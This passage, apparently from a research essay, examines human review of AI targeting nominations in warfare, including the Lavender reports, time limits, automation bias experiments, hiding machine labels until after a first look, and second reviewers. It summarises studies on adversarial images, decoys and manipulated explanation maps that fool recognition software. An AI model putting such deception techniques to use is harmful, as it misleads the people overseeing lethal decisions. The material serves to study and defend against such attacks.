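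A longer IDF statement, published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, describes three decisions (IDF, 2024). A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says that an entry in Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target, and that the tools give analysts better access to relevant information and reduce the risk of errors.

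Neither statement mentions the 20-second claim or gives a minimum or typical review time. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers may skip an examination that the written procedure requires. The accounts of what the software does are harder to reconcile. The IDF denies using an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, while the NZ Herald reports that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

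Later evidence hasn't settled the dispute. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80%, but the claim is second-hand. Sylvia (2025) notes that the IDF has not let outsiders examine the systems, though he concludes from the available information that it uses AI to expand and speed up targeting, not to refine it. In JUSTICE (2026), a legal magazine, Tal Mimran writes that the final decision is made in a "Target Room", where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets. Mimran has been a reserve legal adviser to the head of the IDF's southern command, so he probably knows the procedure well but isn't neutral. If the people in that room see only the earlier reviewer's conclusion, they are in much the same position as the later reviewers at Minab.

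### What fits into 20 seconds

A reviewer has to infer membership of an armed group from intercepted calls, contacts and movements, because it isn't visible in a photograph. At a common reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 20 seconds is enough to read 80 words. Some checks need much less time. Airport screeners, for example, spend only a few seconds on most images, but they are looking for objects, such as guns, that are visible in an X-ray.

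The law of war requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. When software has marked a person as a target, a real check would include roughly the following tasks. The answers are rough judgements.

| Part of the check | Does it fit in 20 seconds? |
|---|---|
| Read the name, label and score | Yes |
| Confirm the target's sex | Usually, if the file has a photograph or a recording |
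| See how old the newest evidence is | Yes, if the screen displays the date |
| Confirm that the name, phone and address belong to one person | Only if someone has already matched them |
| Read or listen to the intelligence behind the label | No |
| Look for an innocent explanation, such as a shared name or a second-hand phone | No |
| Find out who is at the location now | No, this usually needs fresh surveillance |
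| Estimate the likely harm to civilians | No |

The IDF's account implies that different people may do these tasks at different stages, so one officer's 20 seconds need not cover all of them. But the tasks that fit into 20 seconds mostly involve reading the file, and an officer doing them would miss evidence that an enemy had planted there. A minimum as low as the 5 seconds ARI proposes for autonomous engagements would not have lengthened the reported checks.

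### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. One explanation is that each moment of looking gives a little unreliable evidence, and a longer look averages out more of the noise. Accuracy rises steeply at first and then levels off, once the person has learned what the display can show. A common formula for this curve is

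*d*(*t*) = *λ* × (1 − e<sup>−*β*(*t* − *δ*)</sup>)

Here *d* is the distance between the bell curves for false and correct nominations, in standard deviations, and *t* is the viewing time. Useful evidence starts to arrive at time *δ* and then builds up at rate *β*. The ceiling, *λ*, depends on the data.

The table uses invented values, with *δ* set to 2 seconds and *β* to 0.1 per second. The ceiling is 2 for ordinary errors, the same as for the fairly capable reviewer in the earlier examples, and 1 for good decoys. The reviewer blocks about 12% of correct nominations in every case.

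| Viewing time | Ordinary errors caught | Good decoys caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 48% | 27% |
| 20 seconds | 70% | 37% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 44% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 44% |

After a minute, more review time adds almost nothing, and reviewers do worse with five minutes on a good decoy than with ten seconds on an ordinary error. As at Minab, only new evidence would increase the share of errors they could catch.

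Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Reviewing the output for longer wouldn't correct either problem. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a person approving a ready-made target profile generated by software lacks the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful, whereas a tool that only displays the collected information leaves that judgement open.

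### Experiments that made people wait

Several experiments have tested whether delay makes people better at rejecting wrong machine advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how long an algorithm took to answer in simple visual recognition tasks, online and in person. When answers came more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. Interviews suggested that people often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

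That result is less reassuring under deception. Recognition software that is usually right counts as a good algorithm, so a delay might make reviewers more willing to follow it, even when an enemy has fooled it. The effect of delay on trust is also uncertain. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, report that people trust an algorithm's predictions less when they arrive slowly, while Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may equate slowness with quality and trust a slow system too much.

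Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared a wait with two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, giving their own answer, or clicking a button.

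When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it to the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three forcing designs combined. They picked the right ingredient in 8% of those cases, compared with 27% with forcing. People who had no AI picked the right one in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether waiting works as well as answering first.

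Forcing also had drawbacks. Over all questions, participants found the right ingredient about equally often with and without it (57% and 56%), which suggests that forcing made them miss some correct answers when the AI was right. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, so a command that let reviewers choose their favourite interface might get the least protective one. On the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding thought.

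In target review, the machine's label is often on the screen from the start. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of extra time under that condition in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as past failures and weekly study hours, and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. Each test question lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. In 8 of the 36 questions, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where participants should have known enough to notice the error.

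Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by an estimated one percentage point or so (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), so the true effect could be very small. On the other 28 questions, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was also wrong on 7 of those 28. Extra time seems to have helped participants reject errors they could recognise, but made little difference to the others.

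The experiment also shows how a timer can produce idle waiting. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the available time, while 24 said they did so occasionally and 8 said rarely or never. A target reviewer under pressure could likewise decide in five seconds and spend the remaining time reading the next file, and the timer would still record a full-length review.

### More time for uncertain cases

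Giving every nomination a long review takes a lot of reviewers' time, so Rastogi and colleagues tried giving more time to the cases where the AI was least confident. In a second experiment with 479 people, participants knew three facts about each student that the AI did not. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and 10 seconds for each high-confidence one. Another had the same times and was also told whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Two comparison groups had the same average time. One had 17.5 seconds for every question, and the other had 10 or 25 seconds at random.

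Overall accuracy was 61% to 62% in all four groups. But when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, participants who were told its confidence answered 43.8% of questions correctly, against 36% to 38% in the other three groups. Extra time without the confidence label made little difference. People working without the AI's prediction scored 61.8% on the same questions, so even the best of the four groups would have done better without it.

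Without the label, allotting review time by the AI's confidence may also have made people distrust good advice. They agreed with high-confidence predictions 84% of the time, versus about 88% in the comparison groups. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long reviews of low-confidence predictions led participants to underrate the AI.

The method relies on low confidence as a sign of error, but a successful deception produces errors with high confidence. If an enemy builds a decoy that the software labels "missile launcher" with a score of 98%, the decoy gets the shortest review. In the invented example above, reviewing good decoys for 10 seconds instead of the uniform 17.5 would cut the share caught from about 36% to 27%. Rastogi and colleagues did not test deception, but they advise keeping some review time for high-confidence cases in case the confidence is poorly calibrated.

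A command could instead give long reviews to a random share of high-scoring nominations, so that no score guarantees a quick look. It could also base review time on the harm a mistake would cause, estimated for example from the number of people living nearby. Making a decoy more convincing would then not shorten its review, though an enemy might still place it where the rule allows a short one.

### A timer or a list of checks

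A fixed minimum review time is easy to enforce in software and easy to audit. It would prevent approvals made in a few seconds and give a reviewer who wants to look harder some protection from a hurried commander. But the same minimum would be too long for a clear image and too short for a file of intercepted calls, and it wouldn't require anyone to look for new evidence.

A required list of checks might have the reviewer record what supports the label apart from the machine's score, how old the newest evidence is, what innocent explanation could fit, and when someone last observed the location. Any answer of "unknown" would block approval until someone resolved it. Review time would then vary with the case, and staff hours would rise most for files with weak evidence.

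The experiments give only indirect support for such a list. Buçinca and colleagues mentioned checklists as a way to force thought but did not test one. Reviewers can also fill in answers by rote, and a checklist must include the right checks. The reported Lavender practice was in effect a checklist with a single item, the target's sex. An enemy who learns the items will try to plant false evidence for each, which is harder than fooling one recognition system but still possible.

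Supervisors could test whether reviewers perform the checks by inserting false nominations that each fail a single checklist item, for example one whose only supporting evidence is five years old, and measuring how often reviewers catch each failure. Review times would still serve as a warning sign. If a reviewer completed the whole list and approved a target in 20 seconds, a supervisor should reopen the file before anyone acts on it.

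## Raw imagery before machine markings

The Israeli army reportedly let officers accept the names Lavender proposed without looking at the raw intelligence behind them. A command could instead require reviewers to examine the raw material before they see the software's label. Reviewers would open a nomination and see the image or signal as the sensor delivered it, without a box, label or score. They would record what the object appears to be, or that they can't tell, and how certain they are. The system would store that answer where nobody could edit it, and only then show the software's markings and ask for a decision.

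A button that hides the overlay would be a much weaker measure than showing the raw imagery first. People press such a button when something looks odd, so a good deception would give them no reason to press it. The optional comparison of satellite images at Minab had the same weakness. Hiding the overlay also comes too late, because a reviewer who has already read "missile launcher" can't forget it.

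The rule has to cover more than the box drawn on the image. A file name, or a queue that holds only suspected launchers, reveals the label just as clearly. At Minab the misleading marking was a database entry, and an unmarked photograph in a folder of naval targets would not have counted as a raw view.

### What a marking does to the rest of the scene

In the 1990s the US Army paid for research on how markings affect people who search terrain. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them military, looked through a simulated helmet display for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly country shown on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards soldiers, and became a lock-on symbol once the object was in view. In one trial out of ten, there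 was also a nuclear device within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers made it stand out more than the other objects and told participants that reporting it took precedence.

The arrows made people much faster at finding mines. But participants found the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it lay near a marked tank, compared with 72% when it lay near an unmarked soldier. The arrow pointed to a real tank each time, so a correct marking made people miss the more important object.

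Part of the gap is probably because each trial ended with the first object reported. The arrow led people quickly to the tank, while those looking for an unmarked soldier had to search more of the landscape. Target review is similar, because a reviewer who approves the vehicle in the box usually stops looking. With 16 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and tanks and soldiers also differ in appearance.

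Yeh (2000) later reported in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that people noticed unexpected targets near a marked object more often when the markings were only partly reliable. This resembles the finding that constantly accurate aids produce more automation bias. Showing reviewers the image without markings first might get them to search the whole scene without any need to make the recognition software less reliable, but Yeh and her colleagues compared marked with unmarked objects and didn't test delayed marking.

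*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cites earlier meta-analyses which found that automated aids tend to interfere with performance when they are less than about 70% reliable. Monfort cautions that this threshold is an average over widely varied studies, and proposes to examine it more closely for finding and identifying battlefield vehicles. Software that is well above the threshold on ordinary vehicles may still fall below it on vehicles an enemy has altered.

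### Radiologists who judged before the AI

The most relevant test of the proposed order comes from veterinary medicine. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of 40 dogs and report which of 33 findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the AI's output and could revise. The researchers compared the answers with the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and chose many of the images because those radiologists had disagreed about them.

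| Result | Saw the AI's output at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Wrong AI flags rejected (clearer findings only) | 59% | 64% |
| Correct AI flags rejected (clearer findings only) | 11% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

The third row corresponds to a catch rate, and the fourth to a false alarm rate. Judging first improved both, but neither difference is reliable. Based on the published standard errors, the gain in the share of wrong flags rejected could be anywhere from about −5 to +15 percentage points.

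A more sensitive comparison gives better evidence that the marking itself affects what people report. The software put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who judged the images before seeing the triangles reported 25% and 40%. They rarely changed their minds afterward, so the triangles can't explain much of their increase. The findings just above the threshold were probably somewhat easier to see. The increase was about 13 points larger among radiologists who saw the triangles from the start, a statistically significant difference.

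The influence of the flags almost disappeared for findings critical to the animal's health. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the AI's flags immediately and 65% when they made their own judgment first. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may take more care over critical findings. If so, target reviewers might resist markings better than these averages imply, because every nomination is a life-and-death decision. But the researchers planned this comparison only after seeing the results, and a reviewer who makes 50 such decisions a day may stop taking special care over any of them.

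The eight radiologists who judged the images before seeing the AI's answers later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so on ordinary images they would have done better if they had relied on it more. They also rated it less useful than the other group did.

Earlier researchers have often reported this kind of neglect. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues based three visual detection experiments, with nearly 275 students, on evidence that people often underuse automated aids as well as relying on them too much. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. A commander who has reviewers look at unmarked imagery first should therefore expect to lose some of the software's help. That loss is worth accepting where deception is likely, but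 harder to justify for a sensor that the enemy has no practical way to fool.

The radiologists in Fogliato's study were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on a disagreement with the AI if they had made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In target review, another officer should examine any case where the reviewer's first answer differs from the machine's label. The system would have to send that officer the case automatically, because the reviewer may feel no need to ask.

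### When people abandon a correct first answer

Other people defer to the machine far more readily. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that simulated a drone mission. Participants saw a series of eight grey images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

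When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). They had no sound reason to do so, since the robot had told them it could make mistakes and its advice contained no information. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for initial answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

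The first experiment's figures imply that people abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The second experiment's figures are less consistent. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, and Holbrook and colleagues report that people were more likely to keep correct answers, which should have left accuracy even higher. The reversal rates are probably more reliable than the final accuracy.

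Holbrook and colleagues warn that they didn't intend the task to represent real military targeting. It differs from target review mainly in that participants could look at the image for as long as they liked, but the decisive symbol was gone and they had only a memory of it. The veterinary radiologists still had the X-ray in front of them, along with a median of nine years' experience. The West Point cadets in Kahn's experiment, who also answered before receiving advice, switched to wrong AI advice at an adjusted rate of 8.3%. These comparisons suggest that people are more likely to keep a first answer when they are trained and can check it against the picture than when they have only an impression to rely on.

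In the first drone experiment, people who reversed their answer when the robot disagreed had also been less confident at the start. They had initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. After reversing, their confidence was still 48, so they had adopted the robot's answer without becoming surer that it was right. A reviewer with an unclear image is quite often similarly unsure, and an enemy can make more images unclear by hiding things under trees or netting.

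The benefit of an unmarked first look therefore depends on what the command does with the reviewer's first answer. The strict reviewer from the earlier example objects to 8 of 10 false nominations and to about 122 of 990 correct ones. If the reviewer makes these judgements before seeing the overlay, the table shows what might remain of the objections afterwards.

| After the overlay appears | Objections to false nominations | Objections to correct nominations |
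|---|---|---|
| The reviewer drops 5% of objections, as the radiologists did with their disagreements | 7.6 | about 116 |
| The reviewer gives in as often as people did in the first drone experiment | 3.8 | about 35 |
| The reviewer may not withdraw an objection | 8 | about 122 |

Withdrawing objections removes most of the mistaken ones, but it also loses more than half of the catches. Forbidding withdrawal keeps every catch but leaves 130 disputed nominations in every 1,000, which would take another officer about 22 hours to settle at ten minutes each.

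A compromise would let reviewers withdraw an objection only if they could point to something in the image that they had overlooked. People who change their answer without becoming more certain would have nothing to point to. This is an inference from the confidence ratings in Holbrook and colleagues' study, which didn't test such a rule.

The first answers are useful even if reviewers later abandon them. If reviewers in one district start to write "lorry" where the software reports launchers, a supervisor can see the pattern by comparing the two records, even if every reviewer went on to accept the software's answer. The pattern would not appear in a system that stores only final decisions.

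### Images that people and software read differently

Seeing the raw image before the machine's markings helps most when people and software fail on different images. The taped stop sign was such an image, but it is uncertain how far that example generalizes.

In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, a short paper funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) say that deceptive images don't fool people in the same way as they fool neural networks, and that people are generally unable to detect such images. Both can be true because someone may see nothing suspicious about the patterned tarpaulin on a lorry and still recognise the lorry. In target review, recognising the object is enough, so reviewers should be asked on the first screen what the object is, not whether anyone has tampered with it.

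Analysts who can't see the tampering tend to rely on explanation maps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. McCoppin and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate these maps too. In one attack they describe, the image fools the classifier while the altered map hides the class the attacker was aiming for. An explanation map can be as misleading as the label, so the system should withhold it until the analyst has given a first answer.

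McCoppin's group was building a tool in which analysts sort images into "poisoned" and "benign", partly to learn which attacks are really invisible to people, but the paper gives no results from it. The group also suggests comparing the software's explanation with a model of where people normally look, since a mismatch could reveal manipulation, but notes that attackers can fool such models too. A person's recorded first answer allows a similar comparison without adding another model for an enemy to attack, though it takes staff time.

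Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, complicate the idea that people and machines see differently. They collected images other researchers had built to fool neural networks and asked online volunteers to guess the machine's wrong label. In one version, they asked what the image was without mentioning the machine's answer. Seven of the eight experiments appear below. "Matched" means that a person, or the people who judged an image, chose the machine's label more often than chance.

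| Images | Choice | People who matched | Images that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Abstract patterns | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Patterns like television static | Which of eight images fits the label | 81% | 100% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
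| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

These percentages make people's skill look greater than it is. In the first experiment, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who knew the answer for about half the images and guessed on the rest would get a similar score.

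The results support hiding the label. Zhou and Firestone remark that some of these images "make sense" once a person knows what the machine called them. A reviewer who first reads "launcher" may start to see a tube and a cab in a jumble of shapes, and the resemblance then seems to confirm the software's answer.

The experiments also suggest that an unaided reviewer would usually name an object correctly despite the deception if the object's identity is clear. In the experiment with digits, Zhou and Firestone had to rule out the original digit as an answer because earlier researchers had found that people still saw it after the image was altered. Few people would call an orange a power drill because of its surface texture, though they could often guess that the machine had.

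The abstract patterns did not depict any object, and people tended to agree with the machine about them even when nobody asked them to imitate it. Netting, scrap metal and shadows in a poor image may resemble these patterns more than a recognizable object such as an orange. The reviewer and the software could then make the same mistake independently, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

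Zhou and Firestone expect this overlap to be common among practical attacks. They propose that alterations that are visible, work from many angles and fool more than one good recognition system will tend to produce images that people also judge to resemble the false label. A slight rotation or change of scale often undoes alterations too faint for people to see. If the conjecture is right, an unmarked first look protects best against faint digital tampering, because the object looks unaltered to the reviewer. It protects less well against physical deceptions that survive the changing view from a drone. The reviewer may still catch these, since an object can look somewhat like a launcher without being mistaken for one.

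Zhou and Firestone's evidence has limits when applied to target review. The networks they studied, including AlexNet and Inception V3, date from before 2018, and current systems may fail on other kinds of image. The volunteers chose from short lists of labels and had no military training. Some improved over the eight trials with static-like patterns, which led the researchers to suggest that people could learn to read such images. That skill would be useful for staff who investigate suspected deceptions, but it could be harmful at the first look, where the reviewer should report the object and not predict the software's answer.

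### Data and deceptions that defeat the unaided eye

A physical decoy is the clearest case in which viewing the raw imagery first adds little, because a well-made one fools people with or without the machine's box around it.

An enemy can also design an image to fool both people and software. Zhou and Firestone describe work in which researchers passed altered images through a model of the human retina and made people mistake a dog for a cat. The effect appeared when people saw the image for 63 milliseconds and had few answers to choose from. Nobody reviews a target that fast, so the experiment shows only that one image can fool both under narrow conditions, but it is another reason not to rush the first look.

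If reviewers catch most altered surfaces but fewer than half of good decoys, an adaptive enemy will switch to decoys. Suppose an unmarked first look catches 90% of vehicles with deceptive patterns and, as in the earlier examples, 44% of good decoys. It would catch 67% of an equal mixture, but 44% once the enemy uses only decoys. The first look would still make the deception more expensive, because a full-size dummy costs more than paint.

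Some sensor data mean little to most people without processing. A radar image records returned radio energy, and a vehicle can appear as a cluster of bright points whose pattern changes with the viewing angle. A trained radar analyst can often interpret the raw image, but anyone else can only guess or answer "can't tell". The drone experiments suggest that people who guess will often give way to the machine, since those with low confidence did so most often. For such data, the command needs either specialists to take the first look or an unmarked camera picture of the same place. The camera picture is the better choice against deception if the enemy would have to fool both kinds of sensor.

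For intercepted calls, the raw data is the recording or the full transcript in its original language. Reviewing it before the label appears requires a linguist and takes much longer than glancing at a photograph. A software-generated translation or summary is already a kind of overlay. So is a link analysis that connects a phone number to a named person, and in systems like Lavender that connection may be the mistake.

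Raw data can also be false. If the enemy has spoofed the sensor, both the reviewer and the software receive a bad signal, and removing the overlay does not correct it.

Small objects are hard to find in unmarked imagery. Software may find a vehicle a few pixels wide in an image that covers several square kilometers, and a person without a cue could search for an hour and miss it. The experiments by Yeh and colleagues show how much time a cue can save. The system could solve most of the problem by revealing the object's location without its label. It would briefly show the whole scene, then an enlarged, unmarked view centered on the object, and withhold the label and score until the reviewer had answered. This gives up some protection, because the reviewer knows that the software flagged something at the center, but the reviewer must still decide what it is.

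Reviewers know that the software nominated every item in an ordinary queue, since only nominations reach them. If 99% of nominations are correct, a reviewer who writes "military vehicle" every time will nearly always be right, and the answer given before seeing the machine's markings becomes as mechanical as the approval it was meant to improve. Mixing in unmarked images of places the software did not nominate would make that automatic answer wrong more often. If these made up a third of all items, reviewers would have 50% more images to examine. The command could use fewer, but reviewers would then have less reason to look carefully.

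### Seconds per item and how to test the gain

Requiring a first answer did not measurably slow the veterinary radiologists. They averaged 189 seconds per image in one group and 191 in the other, including time spent on the AI's output. Fogliato and colleagues had expected a substantial delay, and they mention other experiments in which making people deliberate took longer. Their own study was too small to rule out such a delay. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, and the published standard errors are compatible with a difference of about 80 seconds in either direction.

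Eighty extra seconds on each of 50 nominations would take a reviewer about 67 minutes a day, or 14% of an eight-hour shift. Ten extra seconds would take about eight minutes. For images, the first look is therefore probably one of the less time-consuming safeguards, and most of the added time would go to settling the additional disagreements. For intercepted calls, most of it would go to reading. Holbrook and colleagues did not report how many seconds the first answer added in their study.

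None of these experiments involved people who approve real targets, but a command could run its own comparison with injected false nominations. The system would randomly choose half of them to show unmarked first, show the rest with the overlay from the start, and count how many of each the reviewers caught. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gain as small as the radiologists' (from 59% to 64%), it would need about 1,500 tests in each half. The ten-person unit from the earlier example, with one test in every 34 nominations, would need more than 200 working days to run that many. Confirming a gain of 20 points would take only about 80 tests in each half, or roughly 11 days. The unit should run the comparison separately for altered surfaces and for decoys.

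## Second reviewers in laboratory experiments

A command could also have two people judge every nomination without knowing each other's decisions. If each misses 20% of false nominations and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%, as calculated earlier. How many valid nominations are wrongly rejected depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the strict reviewer from the earlier examples and assumes that mistaken objections are also independent.

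| Rule | False nominations caught (of 10) | Correct nominations blocked (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | about 122 |
| Two reviewers, one objection blocks | 9.6 | about 229 |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 6.4 | about 15 |

If both reviewers must object to block a nomination, the pair catches fewer errors than one reviewer would. A second reviewer therefore protects against deception only if a single objection can block a nomination, and that rule nearly doubles the number of correct nominations blocked. The rule is still better than asking one reviewer to be more suspicious. In the bell-curve model, a single reviewer who lowered the threshold for objecting far enough to catch 9.6 false nominations would block about 398 correct ones.

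The 4% figure is too low if people tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20%, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the joint miss rate to 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 triples it to 12%. A shared record that misleads both reviewers, as at Minab, pushes the correlation towards 1. But even reviewers with separate files will miss some of the same decoys, because some decoys are hard for anyone to spot.

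### When two people share the checking

The formula treats *m* as fixed, but people may try less hard when they know someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. Most of the recent experiments on social loafing in checking tasks come from one group at the Technical University of Berlin.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes one experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening two raw readings, though this took time away from two other tasks. Some participants were solely responsible for the checking. Others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

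People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person did alone. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the counts measure how often people checked, not how many errors they would have caught.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together did no better than one person. Other participants also had a partner but expected individual feedback. They found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep people's performance up.

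Whether a loafing pair beats one person depends on how good that person is. Suppose someone working alone catches a share *p* of errors, and each member of a pair catches only three quarters of that. If their misses are independent, the pair catches

1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)² = 1.5*p* − 0.5625*p*²

This is larger than *p* only if 0.5 is larger than 0.5625*p*, so the pair wins only when *p* is below about 0.89.

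| One person alone | Pair, full effort | Pair, each at three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (good decoys, in the earlier examples) | 69% | 55% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% |
| 89% | 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 92% |

Loafing reduces the benefit of a second reviewer most where people are already good at the task. At 80%, the command uses twice as many reviewers and gets a quarter of the improvement it expected. The more encouraging result in the decoy row depends on reviewers judging independently, which is hardest to believe there because whatever makes a decoy convincing to one person probably convinces the next.

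Adding still more reviewers can make review less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. For example, if a lone reviewer catches 90% of problems and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three reviewers together catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

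### Seeing the first verdict

In those experiments, both partners worked at the same time. Target reviewers more often work one after the other, and the second may see what the first decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments on this arrangement that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, neither put in less effort than a person working alone. When the second checker could see them and the first was highly reliable, the second checked much less and found fewer defects. In both arrangements, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

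Cymek then repeated the comparison with a single task modelled on reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy, blurred images for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. One image in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and 21 believed they were the second. Nobody saw anyone else's marks. The partners' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

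People in pairs showed no sign of loafing. One person alone found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, although pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms (3.0 against 1.6 per 320 images). Cymek points out that pairs did slightly better than two independent people with the solo catch rate, who would have found 65% by her calculation and 64% by the published averages. But each person in a pair also found somewhat more targets than a person alone, 50% in the first position and 46% in the second, though this difference may be due to chance. Two independent people with those rates would have found 73%, so the people in a pair probably missed the same targets slightly more often than independent people would.

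It is unclear why these participants did not loaf, since they too had been told that only the team's result would count. Having a single task does not seem to explain it, because the 2022 experiment with hidden ratings involved three tasks and also found no loafing. Working in sequence may make people feel more responsible than working side by side, but no experiment described here compared the two directly.

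In Cymek's second experiment, with 19 people in each group, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspectors. A script produced these marks, which were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and absent in the last, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. In that last quarter, second inspectors found on average 3.05 of the nine targets, people working alone found 3.21, and first inspectors found 4.00. These differences were not significant. But over the whole session, second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9).

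They also became more reluctant to mark anything new, averaging 0.42 false alarms each, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. A mark in this task corresponds to an objection in target review, and an unmarked image corresponds to an approval. A target reviewer who behaved the same way would hesitate to object to a target that a colleague had approved, which helps when the colleague is right and does harm when an enemy has fooled the colleague.

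The last quarter was probably an easy test of the second inspectors because every mark disappeared at once. They uncovered slightly more of each image then, which Cymek thinks was probably because of their partner's misses. A second inspector would get no such warning from a colleague who is fooled by one good decoy in an otherwise faultless week.

Pairs found similar shares of the last-quarter targets whether marks were hidden (70%) or visible (67%), so the experimental case for hiding verdicts depends mostly on the 2022 results. Cymek also describes a document-checking study in which second readers missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. A first reviewer's excellent record on ordinary errors could therefore make the second reviewer more likely to miss a deception.

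### When a machine inspects first

A target reviewer is a second inspector, because the software checks first. Cymek and two colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement in *Lean back or lean in?*, with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The published averages suggest that 22 students worked alone and 20 worked after a robot arm that had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter the robot missed 5 of 24 defects.

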